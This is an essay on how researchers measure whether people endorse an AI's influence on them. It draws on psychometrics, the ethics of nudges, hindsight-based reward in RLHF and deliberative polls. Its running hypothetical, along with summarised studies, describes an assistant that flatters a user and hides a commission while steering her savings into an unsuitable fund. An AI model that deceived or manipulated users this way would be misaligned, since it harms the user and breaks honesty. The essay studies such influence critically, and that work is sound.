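# Measures of whether people endorse AI influence: how far they agree, and what to do when they conflict

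## Four measures of endorsement and what agreement between them would show

Conversations with AI systems can change what people believe and choose. People would stand by some of these changes after learning how they came about, but not others. Endorsement means accepting as one's own both a change in belief, preference or choice and the way it came about. Researchers cannot observe endorsement directly, so they use proxies. They ask the person once she knows how the influence worked, ask her again later, ask outsiders, or check whether the new belief is true. These measures can produce quite different results for the same conversation, and it is often unclear whether the difference is a real conflict or just poor measurement.

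### A saver, a fund and four scores

In an invented case, a woman keeps $20,000 in a savings account and asks an AI assistant whether that is sensible. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on one investment fund. The assistant compliments her on thinking ahead, warns that inflation is reducing the value of her cash, and recommends the fund without mentioning the commission. She moves the money. Earning the commission is a hidden incentive, meaning an aim that the AI pursues in the conversation and does not disclose.

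Each proxy gets a score from 0 to 100:

| Measure | What it is | In the saver's case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debrief rating | The person's evaluation after someone tells her how and why the AI tried to influence her | That afternoon a researcher explains the commission and the flattery. She is annoyed, but thinks she might have moved the money anyway | 70 |
| Delayed judgement | Her evaluation after time has passed or consequences have become known | A year later she wants the money for a house deposit and discovers the exit charge | 35 |
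| Third-party verdict | A judgement of the influence by people, or a model, that did not undergo it | Ten outsiders read the transcript, knowing about the commission | 60 |
| Accuracy measure | A check of whether the resulting belief is true or the resulting choice meets her stated needs | The fund meets one of the five needs she wrote down beforehand | 20 |

Before the conversation, she listed five needs: access within two years, low fees, no exit charge, little risk of loss and a return above inflation. The fund meets only the last. The timing of the list matters because an assistant that can persuade her to choose a fund can probably also change what she thinks she needs.

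Researchers usually compare these measures with an immediate rating, which the person gives right after the conversation. It is easy to collect, but the saver gives it before anyone has told her what the AI system did. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her. They doubt that asking her about it works well, because people can be mistaken about what a system did, and asking whether it influenced them can itself push them towards yes (acquiescence bias). A debrief rating could have a similar problem, because a researcher who has just described a trick has also hinted at which answer he expects.

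A debriefing does not remove all of the influence either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) recounts a dispute about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it made her better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge may have given her the preferences she now judges with, and he proposes that she should agree both before and after. His objection could apply to both the saver's debrief rating and her delayed judgement, since she gives them after the assistant has talked to her.

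A study that reports delayed endorsement also needs to report the length of the delay. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement relative to an end point, *T*, as the degree to which a person still supports the path she took when she assesses it from her preferences at that point. At three months, with the fund up and no house in prospect, the saver might have given 75. At one year she gives 35. Neither score is an error, because they measure her endorsement at different times. Researchers also have to decide whether she may imagine changing just the fund or her use of an assistant altogether.

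### What she would be accepting

The definition of endorsement covers both the change and how it came about, and philosophers have reasons for keeping the second part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a test from John Christman: someone acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting, in a minimally rational way, on how she acquired it. A debrief rating is about as close as a survey gets to this test, but Christman requires only that she not reject the desire, so an indifferent saver who gives a rating of 50 might pass without really accepting it. Also, no one knows how much a participant reflects in the last five minutes of an online study.

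People can also have preferences about how their preferences are changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these preference-change preferences and gives the demand for a right not to be manipulated as an example. The saver may be content to own the fund and still object to being flattered into buying it.

Endorsement may be more than one thing. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, notes that theories of autonomy appeal to different versions of it: wanting to have the desire that moves you, taking that desire to be a reason for acting, or not being alienated from it. She argues that certain agents pose a problem for all these theories unless we distinguish two forms of endorsement. If she is right, two careful measures could disagree because each captures a different form.

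A more mundane version of the same trouble comes from the wording of questionnaires. After the conversation, a researcher can ask the saver about at least four objects:

- the advice (was the fund a good recommendation?)
- the assistant (was it competent, honest, pleasant?)
- the changed belief (do funds really beat savings accounts?)
- the method of influence (was it acceptable to persuade her like that?)

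She could answer no, yes, yes and no without contradicting herself. Only the last two answers bear directly on whether she endorses a belief. When the outcome is a choice, as with the fund, the researcher also has to ask her whether she accepts the choice as her own, because a general question about the quality of the advice may not capture this.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful to separate people's views of the assistant from their views of its advice. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, and roughly half saw live warnings about its tactics. Participants rated how true a statement was on a 0–100 slider before and after the conversation, and the difference is the belief shift. They separately rated the assistant's intentions, reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics, then rated whether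 the advice was accurate, well-rounded, biased and helpful, and whether they planned to act on it. The warnings affected views of the assistant and its advice differently, changing ratings of the assistant's ethics a good deal more than plans to act on its advice (standardised differences of 0.85 and 0.52).

After revealing the hidden aim, the researchers repeated the five advice questions. They also asked how far the revelation had changed participants' opinion of the agent or its information, and whether the aim was morally wrong. In the repeated questions, participants rated the advice, so someone who called it less accurate after the reveal had not said whether she disowned the belief it left her with.

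Other researchers observe what people do instead of asking for ratings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants could keep a book they had selected or take a cash bonus, both before and after a message disclosed which products were sponsored. Keeping the book meant giving up the cash, which is an advantage of this measure over a slider rating. But a person may keep a book because she likes it, while thinking poorly of how the assistant sold it to her. Similarly, the saver might keep the fund only because leaving it costs 3%.

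### Reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, begin by observing that every test score reflects both the trait the researcher wants to measure and the method she uses to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because both measure honesty, or because the same people tick the right-hand box on any questionnaire.

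They use this to separate reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, such as two halves of one questionnaire. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The difference is one of degree. Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing give the same answer, and discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different things give different answers. Shared method variance is agreement that comes from how researchers took the measures rather than from what they measured.

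A researcher needs at least two traits and two methods to see all of these at once. Suppose 200 savers have the commission conversation and, after the debrief, each rate how acceptable the influence was and how likeable the assistant was. Outsiders then read the transcripts and rate the same two things. The matrix below shows invented correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two sets of scores and 0 means no linear relation.

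| | Saver: acceptable | Saver: likeable | Outsiders: acceptable | Outsiders: likeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver: acceptable | (0.80) | | | |
| Saver: likeable | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
| Outsiders: acceptable | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.70) | |
| Outsiders: likeable | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | (0.75) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities. The savers' acceptability ratings are fairly consistent with themselves, at 0.80, and the outsiders' are a bit less so, at 0.70.

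The correlation between savers and outsiders is 0.40 on acceptability and 0.45 on likeability. Campbell and Fiske call these values the validity diagonal. Both meet their first requirement, which is that such values be significantly above zero and large enough to justify further study.

The next correlations to compare are 0.25 and 0.20, where both the trait and the method differ. The validity values should be higher than these, and they are. Campbell and Fiske concede that this requirement looks too obvious to state, but note that published tests frequently fail it.

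The correlations of 0.55 and 0.50 are between different traits rated by the same people. Savers who like the assistant also tend to find its influence acceptable, and the outsiders' ratings show the same pattern. The validity values should be higher than these correlations too, but they aren't. A saver's liking for the assistant predicts her acceptability rating better than the outsiders' acceptability ratings do.

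Liking could cause acceptance, but then the two should also correlate when one party rates the liking and the other rates the acceptance. In those cases the correlations drop from 0.55 to 0.25 and 0.20, which is a sign of shared method variance, provided that the reliabilities are comparable. The corresponding drop in Campbell and Fiske's synthetic example is from 0.51 to 0.22. Their remaining requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can't be tested with only two traits, because a single correlation doesn't form a pattern.

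A researcher who published only the 0.40 could fairly report some convergence between savers and outsiders, and nobody would see the problem. Campbell and Fiske complain about this kind of partial reporting. One of the fuller matrices they found, from 1934, covers schoolchildren's traits. Peers' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

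Good convergence doesn't guarantee good discrimination in current AI research either. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the three main criteria to measures of simulated users' personalities. On one dataset, different methods of measuring the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73, and 99% of 360 tests met the convergence criterion, but only 68% met all three.

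#### Measures that are not independent

All of this assumes that the methods differ. Campbell and Fiske describe an assessment of clinical psychologists in which staff, teammates and the psychologists themselves rated 22 traits. Staff and teammates agreed most closely, they suggest, partly because both looked from the outside and partly because the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. The equivalent mistake in the savings case would be to show the ten outsiders the saver's debrief rating along with the transcript. Giving the saver and the outsiders the same loaded description of the commission would also push their answers in the same direction.

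Using a language model as the third party adds a further risk. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by humans and other language models. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones, and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link. The evidence is thin (25 models, and a single uncorrected test with p = 0.04). Still, if a language model rates the assistant's influence on the saver and its rating matches the assistant's description of itself as helpful, the match may reflect similarities between language models more than anything about her.

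What counts as "method" is debatable. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, update the 1959 approach by correcting for measurement error and adding formal statistical tests. They also argue that the second dimension of the matrix, whether it consists of raters, occasions or something else, can carry real information and deserves equal treatment. That seems right for endorsement. The saver learned about an exit charge between the debrief and the delayed judgement, so a researcher who dismissed the gap between 70 and 35 as "occasion effects" would discard important information about her endorsement.

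Campbell and Fiske give three possible reasons why measures fail to converge: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. For the saver, the debrief question and the transcript reading might both be poor instruments. Her score of 70 might mostly reflect that she liked the assistant. Or endorsement may not be a single quantity, as one might infer from Killmister's argument. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and how to combine four conflicting scores is a separate question.

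### How noise imitates conflict

Before any of that, there is a duller explanation to rule out. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, a fact psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. With *r* for correlation and two measures *x* and *y*:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Suppose savers' debrief ratings and outsiders' verdicts truly correlate at 0.6. The debrief questionnaire has several items and a reliability of 0.8, while the outside verdict comes from one hurried reader per transcript and has a reliability of 0.5. Measurement error multiplies the expected correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63, which lowers it from 0.6 to about 0.38. Someone who sees 0.38 in a results table may conclude that savers and outsiders view the influence rather differently,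 when much of the apparent disagreement comes from hurried reading. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would not be expected to exceed about 0.63.

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible here. When two members of Smith and Eslami's team independently labelled 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics and incentives, their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between 0.35 and 0.49. Kappa can't be put straight into the formula as a reliability coefficient, but agreement this low is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single reader.

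Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, did this for automated tests of how persuasive language models are. Persuasiveness is a different construct from endorsement, but the same reasoning applies. Across eight reliable tests, the average correlation between model rankings was 0.25. The correction raised it only to 0.29, well below the 0.7 that they take as a common reference for two measures of one construct. Noise was therefore an unlikely explanation for the low correlation, and the tests could not all be measuring the same thing. If the corrected figure had been 0.7, it would have made sense to collect more data per test.

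The correction has limits that matter with small studies:

- It can be wildly unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, based on realistic values from cognitive tasks, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72. No correlation can exceed 1.
- It assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error can also inflate a correlation. If a saver is in a bad mood when she fills in both questionnaires, her two errors go together and the simple formula no longer applies.
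- The reliabilities are estimates too. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that takes in the uncertainty of all three inputs. In the worked example, take standard errors of 0.06 for the observed correlation and 0.03 and 0.06 for the reliabilities. The corrected 0.6 then has a standard error of about 0.10, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

Debrief ratings are also hard to check for reliability by measuring twice. The saver already knows about the commission after the first debriefing, and an hour later she will remember the number she gave. Researchers therefore need to ask several questions about the same object within one debriefing, so that they can compare her answers to one half of the questions with her answers to the other half. The reliability of outside verdicts is easier to check, because researchers can recruit more readers and split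 them into two groups.

Sampling can also lower correlations. Campbell and Fiske warn that a sample with a narrow range on a trait reduces both reliabilities and correlations. A study that debriefs only the savers who moved their money leaves out everyone who saw through the pitch, and the remaining ratings may vary too little for the measures to correlate.

### Agreement between groups and agreement between people

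Two measures can agree in how they rank experimental conditions or in how they rank individuals, and either kind of agreement can occur without the other.

Imagine eight other savers. Four talk to an assistant with no commission and four to one with a hidden commission. Within each row, the ratings list the same four people in the same order:

| Condition | Debrief ratings | Mean | Delayed judgements | Mean |
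|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | 80, 80, 70, 70 | 75 | 80, 60, 80, 60 | 70 |
| Hidden commission | 50, 50, 40, 40 | 45 | 50, 30, 50, 30 | 40 |

The hidden commission lowers the mean debrief rating and the mean delayed judgement by 30 points each, so the two measures agree closely at the level of conditions. Within each condition, though, the correlation between them is exactly zero. A saver's high debrief rating doesn't help predict whether her delayed judgement will be above or below her group's average. Four people are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern could hold in groups of four hundred.

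Pooling all eight savers in this table gives a correlation of about 0.79, but all of it comes from the difference between the two assistants, so it isn't evidence of agreement between individuals.

Condition-level agreement is easier to obtain partly because averaging over a group cancels random error, while each person's own score still contains all of that person's error. A strong experimental effect also doesn't guarantee a good measure of individuals. *The reliability paradox* describes cognitive tasks that produce robust effects in experiments but do not produce reliable individual differences. If nearly every saver's score drops 25 points on hearing about the commission, the drop is easy to detect, but there is very little variation by which to rank the savers.

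In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants who saw live warnings shifted less towards the chatbot's aim and rated its advice lower than those who saw none. This difference between groups doesn't show that, among participants who saw no warnings, those who shifted most also rated the advice highest.

The kind of agreement needed depends on the use. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know which one people endorse more on average, so it is enough for the measures to agree across conditions. Someone asking whether a particular saver endorses a particular move needs measures that agree about individual people, which is much harder to get.

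Two measures can correlate perfectly across people even when each person's scores differ. If every saver's delayed judgement were exactly half her debrief rating, the correlation would be 1, but the saver's score would still have fallen from 70 to 35. Her accuracy score of 20, which counts needs met out of five, also may not be on the same scale as a feeling of acceptance rated at 70. A researcher who wants to call that difference a 50-point conflict has to explain what a point means on each measure.

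## The view that the influenced person should decide

If a researcher has ruled out noise and the saver's four scores still conflict, one response is to give the saver's own judgements priority over the outsiders' verdict and the accuracy check. The best-known defence of this comes from the debate about nudges. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that people who design choices should try to make the choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". They wrote about cafeterias and pension forms, but their standard applies just as well to an assistant that recommends a fund.

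### "As judged by themselves"

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends the standard by sorting nudges into three groups. In the first, the person already has a clear goal and the nudge helps her reach it. For example, Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan, and she is glad when the university starts to enrol staff automatically. In the second, the person has a self-control problem and knows it, like the smoker who finally quits because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. People would approve of both kinds of nudge beforehand and afterwards, so it hardly matters when someone asks them.

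The third group of cases is harder. Mary's health insurer enrols her in its cheap Bronze plan, and she prefers Bronze. In a parallel world it enrols her in the expensive Gold plan, and she prefers Gold. Thomas, who is seriously ill, follows his doctor's advice to have an operation, but would have been just as content to follow the opposite advice. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no way to choose between the two outcomes in these cases, and that someone then has to inquire into people's welfare directly.

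It is unclear how much authority the standard gives people. Sunstein writes that the ultimate aim is welfare and that people's own judgements are a good, if imperfect, test of it. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden distinguishes two readings. The person's judgement might be the criterion itself, which an official must respect even when he disagrees. Or the criterion might be her actual welfare, which she is usually the best judge of, though an expert could in principle know better. Sugden thinks the first reading fits *Nudge* better. Under that reading, the saver's own ratings settle the question and the accuracy score of 20 can't overturn them, whereas under the second, both the ratings and the score count as evidence.

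Neither reading requires deferring to every rating the saver gives. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends a working presumption in favour of people's choices about their own lives, but only when those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Her immediate rating fails the first condition because she doesn't yet know about the commission.

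Another argument for letting the influenced person decide is that she experienced the influence directly. Surveys about nudges usually ask people to rate a written description of, say, a donation box ticked in advance. Respondents have to imagine how in control they would feel, and people often predict their own reactions badly. People who have just faced the box can report how in control they felt. By the same reasoning, the saver knows better than the ten outsiders whether she felt free to refuse. She has less of an advantage in explaining why she moved the money, since people tend to see themselves as the source of their own actions even when something else played a large part.

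### A debriefing now or a question later

People who think the saver should decide still have to choose between the 70 she gave on the afternoon of the conversation and the 35 she gave a year later.

The argument for the debrief rating is that a debriefing adds the missing information and changes little else. The saver has the same money and plans as she had an hour before. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes an idealised form of Thaler and Sunstein's test in which the person judges the nudge afterwards with all the relevant evidence, as much time and computing power as she needs to weigh it, and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody can run that test, but a debriefing supplies at least one piece of the evidence. Pettigrew adds that the person must be asked about being steered as well as about the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

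A judgement made a year later reflects more than new information. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. It also reviews evidence that people persist with failing plans because of what they have already invested. Both effects would raise the saver's delayed judgement for reasons unrelated to how the assistant treated her. Without them, her 35 might have been even lower.

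Pettigrew has a different worry about relying on later approval. Suppose someone nudges a worker to raise his pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month. Once he retires he will be pleased, because he collects the money and his younger self paid for it. If his later approval were enough to justify the nudge, it would always be legitimate to nudge people into sacrifices that benefit their future selves, which Pettigrew considers far too permissive.

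One reason to wait is that, in the debriefing, the researcher told the saver that the assistant had a motive, but not that the fund had an exit charge. That afternoon she was still predicting how the fund would suit her, partly based on expectations the assistant had given her. The debriefing may also sway her answer, though a question asked a year later can too.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

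In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) state the argument for waiting mathematically. They examine reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People who rate an answer before they know its consequences have to predict them, and the AI system can influence that prediction.

In their model, a person talks to an AI system, then acts, then lives with the results. Three quantities matter:

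- *s* is the state of the world, such as whether the fund has an exit charge.
- *z* is her internal state when the conversation ends, including her beliefs.
- *θ* is her preferences.

Her utility is the sum of the rewards she gets over time, with later rewards discounted. *EU*(*s*, *z*; *θ*) is the utility to expect if the world is in state *s* and she leaves the conversation in state *z*, which affects what she goes on to do. The two definitions are then:

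foresight value = average of *EU*(*s*, *z*; *θ*), with *s* drawn from her own beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of *EU*(*s*, *z*; *θ*), with *s* drawn from a model of the world that the conversation does not affect

They differ only in where *s* comes from. To see why that matters, suppose the fund is worth 90 to the saver if it has no exit charge and 20 if it has one, while her savings account is worth 60 either way. The fund does have the charge. (These are invented utilities, separate from her ratings.)

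1. Before the conversation she thinks a charge is as likely as not. The fund's expected value to her is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55, so she would keep the savings account.
2. The assistant calls the fund flexible, and she now puts the chance of a charge at 10%. Her foresight value rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83, although the fund is the same as before. She moves the money.
3. The hindsight value of that move is 20, because the charge exists whatever she believes. More praise for the fund would raise her expectations further and leave the 20 where it is.
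4. The assistant can still affect hindsight value through what she does. If it tells her about the charge, she stays in savings, and the hindsight value is 60.

Training on foresight therefore favours the sales pitch by 83 to 60, while training on hindsight favours honesty by 60 to 20. The model of the world doesn't have to be accurate. With the chance of a charge estimated at 80%, the fund would score 34 instead of 20, but the assistant couldn't improve that score by being vague. Liang and colleagues also tested the idea by training chatbots and running a study with human shoppers, and the results matched the prediction.

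They also derive a limit on the error from looking only *N* steps ahead. If *γ* is the discount factor, the error in comparing two courses of action is at most *γ*^(*N*+1) / (1 − *γ*) times the range of possible rewards per step. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 per month and monthly rewards between 0 and 1, total utility can differ by at most 10. The bound on the error is then 9 with no hindsight, about 2.5 after a year and about 0.2 after three years. If the saver discounts at this rate, a one-year delay could miss up to about a quarter of the largest possible difference in her total utility.

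On these definitions, a rating given after a debriefing is still a form of foresight. Hearing about the commission might raise the saver's estimate of the chance of an exit charge from 10% to 30%, which would lower her valuation of the fund from 83 to 69. She would still wrongly prefer it to her savings account. But the mathematics doesn't show that anyone has to wait a year to correct this. Liang and colleagues show evaluators simulated outcomes straight away, and a researcher who knew about the exit charge could have told her that afternoon. For beliefs, the dispute between debriefing and delay is mostly about what the person has learned, and a fuller debriefing could settle much of it.

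Because the same *θ* appears in both definitions, the argument covers an assistant that changes what the saver expects, but not one that changes what she wants. Suppose the assistant persuades her that she is an investor at heart and never really needed quick access to her money. The fund, exit charge included, might now be worth 70 to her. Its hindsight value is then also 70, which beats the savings account, but only because the assistant changed what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that leaving preference change out of a model does not solve the problem.

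### When the influence produces the approval

The main objection to letting the influenced person decide is that the influence may have caused her approval. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother, and admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes the test by changing people's preferences.

Sugden's version of the objection applies even without a lasting change in preferences. Thomas favours the operation when his doctor dwells on the benefits and opposes it when the doctor dwells on the risks. His judgement depends on how the doctor presents the choice, so it can't determine how the doctor ought to present it. Sugden adds that Thomas could read a medical website that stresses the risks just before surgery and wish he had refused. A researcher who collects the saver's delayed judgement faces the same difficulty, because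 the saver's answer may depend on what she read about funds that week.

Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out some influence. In one example, Gretchen's employer rearranges its cafeteria so that she picks salad, and she turns out to like it. If she had disliked it, the rearrangement would have failed the standard. This is a fair point about cafeterias, and the standard would also catch a lot of clumsy manipulation by AI systems. But it gets weaker as a system gets better at producing approval.

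A defender could also point out that parents, schools and advertisers shaped the saver's attitude to money long before the assistant did, and that if outside influence disqualified a judgement, nobody's judgement would count. This seems right, but it shows only that influence doesn't always disqualify a judgement. It might still do so when the assistant's owner profits from the preference the assistant produced.

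Another option is to rely on what she wanted beforehand. The saver wrote her list of needs before the conversation, and a researcher could have asked her then how she was willing to have her mind changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* distinguishes these preference-change preferences from meta-preferences, which concern what her preferences should be. The assistant can't have tampered with either if she stated them first. But relying on them also means letting her decide when she knows least. One of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, likes to talk on the phone while driving. A series of vivid warnings puts him off, and he then can't imagine why anyone would do it. He might well have rejected the warnings in advance, but few people would side with the earlier Jonathan.

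Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, want a better kind of later judgement. They consider a cafeteria whose customers learn that someone arranged the food to encourage healthy eating and agree that this was in their interest. This agreement is effectively a debrief rating, and they find it unsatisfying because customers might agree even if they had no bias for the nudge to correct. For example, smaller plates reportedly leave customers just as satisfied, but they may work by introducing a new norm about how much it is acceptable to eat. The nudge would then have created a bias instead of removing one.

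Their alternative is to look for preferences that people have formed by trying things, noticing how they feel about the results and adjusting. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym without being upset about it, but loves her astrochemistry course, has learned that research on the ground may suit her better. Preferences formed this way are fairly stable, and a change of framing doesn't easily shift them. The twelve months alone therefore add little weight to the saver's delayed judgement, which would carry more if she had spent them living with the fund and reconsidering it.

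I doubt this is enough for her case. Fabian and Dold concede that their theory doesn't explain much about why people choose one brand of butter over another, and choosing a fund may be more like choosing butter than choosing a career in space. The process also depends on honest feedback. If the saver takes each of her doubts to the same assistant, the assistant can influence her adjustments too.

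### Approving by different preferences

Some experiences change people so much that it is hard to say whose preferences should count. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative when it changes a core belief, value or practice. The usual example is becoming a parent. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had their particular child, and that even their higher-order preferences may change. So the saver's preferences about how her mind should change could themselves change, which makes them a less safe starting point than they seemed.

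In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard is indeterminate for such decisions, since people might be happy with their choices either way. Mary's choice between health plans raises the same problem on a much smaller scale. They think measures of welfare might settle these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared. Fabian and Dold read Paul and Sunstein's 2019 paper as a defence of approval after the fact, while Pettigrew takes it to be the source of the objection to such approval.

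Asking both before and after, as Pettigrew proposes, isn't enough by itself. He shows this with a case that goes back to the philosopher Krister Bykvist. Someone is deciding whether to adopt a child, and the numbers show how much he values each life:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

He prefers parenthood both before and after he adopts, so a nudge towards adoption passes both times. But he valued his prospects at 128 before adopting and values his life at only 12 afterwards. If he had stayed child-free, he would have kept a life he valued at 120, with a slight regret. Similarly, researchers who ask the saver only whether she prefers the fund to her old account could miss a change that left her much less satisfied with both. They also need to ask how good she thinks each one is.

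Pettigrew's own solution is to take a weighted average over the person's past, present and future selves. If the man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The child-free life scores 120, so the nudge now fails the test, as it should.

The same method gives a more awkward result in another of Pettigrew's cases. The person values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Pettigrew first says that a nudge towards adoption seems illegitimate. But with the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, and he accepts that the nudge is legitimate. Any weight above one thirtieth on the future self is enough to put parenthood ahead before the decision. An AI system that made people enthusiastic enough about the result could win approval in the same way, even from people who would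 have refused at the start.

Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. One could extend this to selves produced by manipulation. But a researcher would then have to know which influences were manipulative before deciding how much weight to give the ratings, and she was collecting the ratings partly to find that out.

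## The view that an outside standard should decide

If the conversation may have produced the saver's approval, a researcher could look for a standard that the assistant can't influence. The two main candidates are the outsiders' verdict and the accuracy check.

### Why outsiders might see more

The case for outsiders starts from an influential account of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On that account, the target is badly placed to report it. The saver took the compliment for politeness, but outsiders who read 200 of the assistant's conversations might notice that the compliment always comes just before the recommendation. They also haven't been flattered and have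 none of their own money at stake.

The account doesn't fit every case, because most people would call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, and the target can hardly fail to notice them. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden. In the saver's case it was, because she didn't know about the commission. But she can learn about the commission in a debriefing too, and after that the outsiders' main advantage is that they are more detached than she is.

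Besides judging transcripts, researchers can apply an outside standard by finding out how people change their minds under good conditions and then checking whether an AI system moves people in the same direction.

### Deliberative polls as the standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, make this comparison using deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, report on the first one, in which 301 people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss rising crime. Organisers have since held more than 150. The procedure, which Fishkin has described in outline, has four steps:

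1. Pollsters draw a random sample of the public and ask how strongly people support or oppose certain proposals, often on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. An advisory committee whose members hold different views prepares balanced briefing materials.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with each other.
4. They answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire.

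The poll's opinion shift is the change in the average answer. Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for treating these shifts as a benchmark. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that the process is fair, so nobody has to decide in advance which way an AI system ought to move its users. Participants also learn facts and hear opposing arguments. Those who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise a reason as a good one.

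That last claim is an assumption. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt openly ask readers to grant it. Neblo, in *Change for the Better?*, had earlier called it the "buried premise" in the case for deliberation. Deliberation can change opinions without improving them. If people change their minds because of conformity or social power, more deliberation could make things worse.

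Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define what an improvement would be. They suppose that each person has a full-consideration attitude to an issue, which is the attitude she would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and the one that best fits her own values and interests. With attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1:

appropriateness = 1 − |actual attitude − full-consideration attitude|

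Nobody can observe what people would think on full consideration, so Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of distortion. They checked whether groups converged, became more extreme or moved towards the views of their male, richer and better-educated members. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls, they found no strong or routine distortion of these kinds. This is reassuring, but a group could avoid all three and still move away from what its members would think on full consideration.

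In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what changes people's opinions, using language models to rate 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups in the United States. When the average support voiced in a group was one point higher on a scale from 0 to 2, its members' average opinion shifted a further 1.6 points out of 10 in that direction. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions better, but new arguments made no detectable difference. The stronger link fits the idea that reasons change people's minds. But the study was observational, and "justification" meant giving examples or anecdotes, which can persuade people without being good evidence.

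### The experiment with 4,088 people

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Three of the polls, from a series called America in One Room, supplied proposals on taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The first of these, described by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend. The fourth poll, run with Meta, was about how AI chatbots should behave and supplied more than half of the 65 proposals.

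The researchers then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six widely used language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants rated the proposals on their topic, talked to the model for about ten minutes and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic, while the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade anyone.

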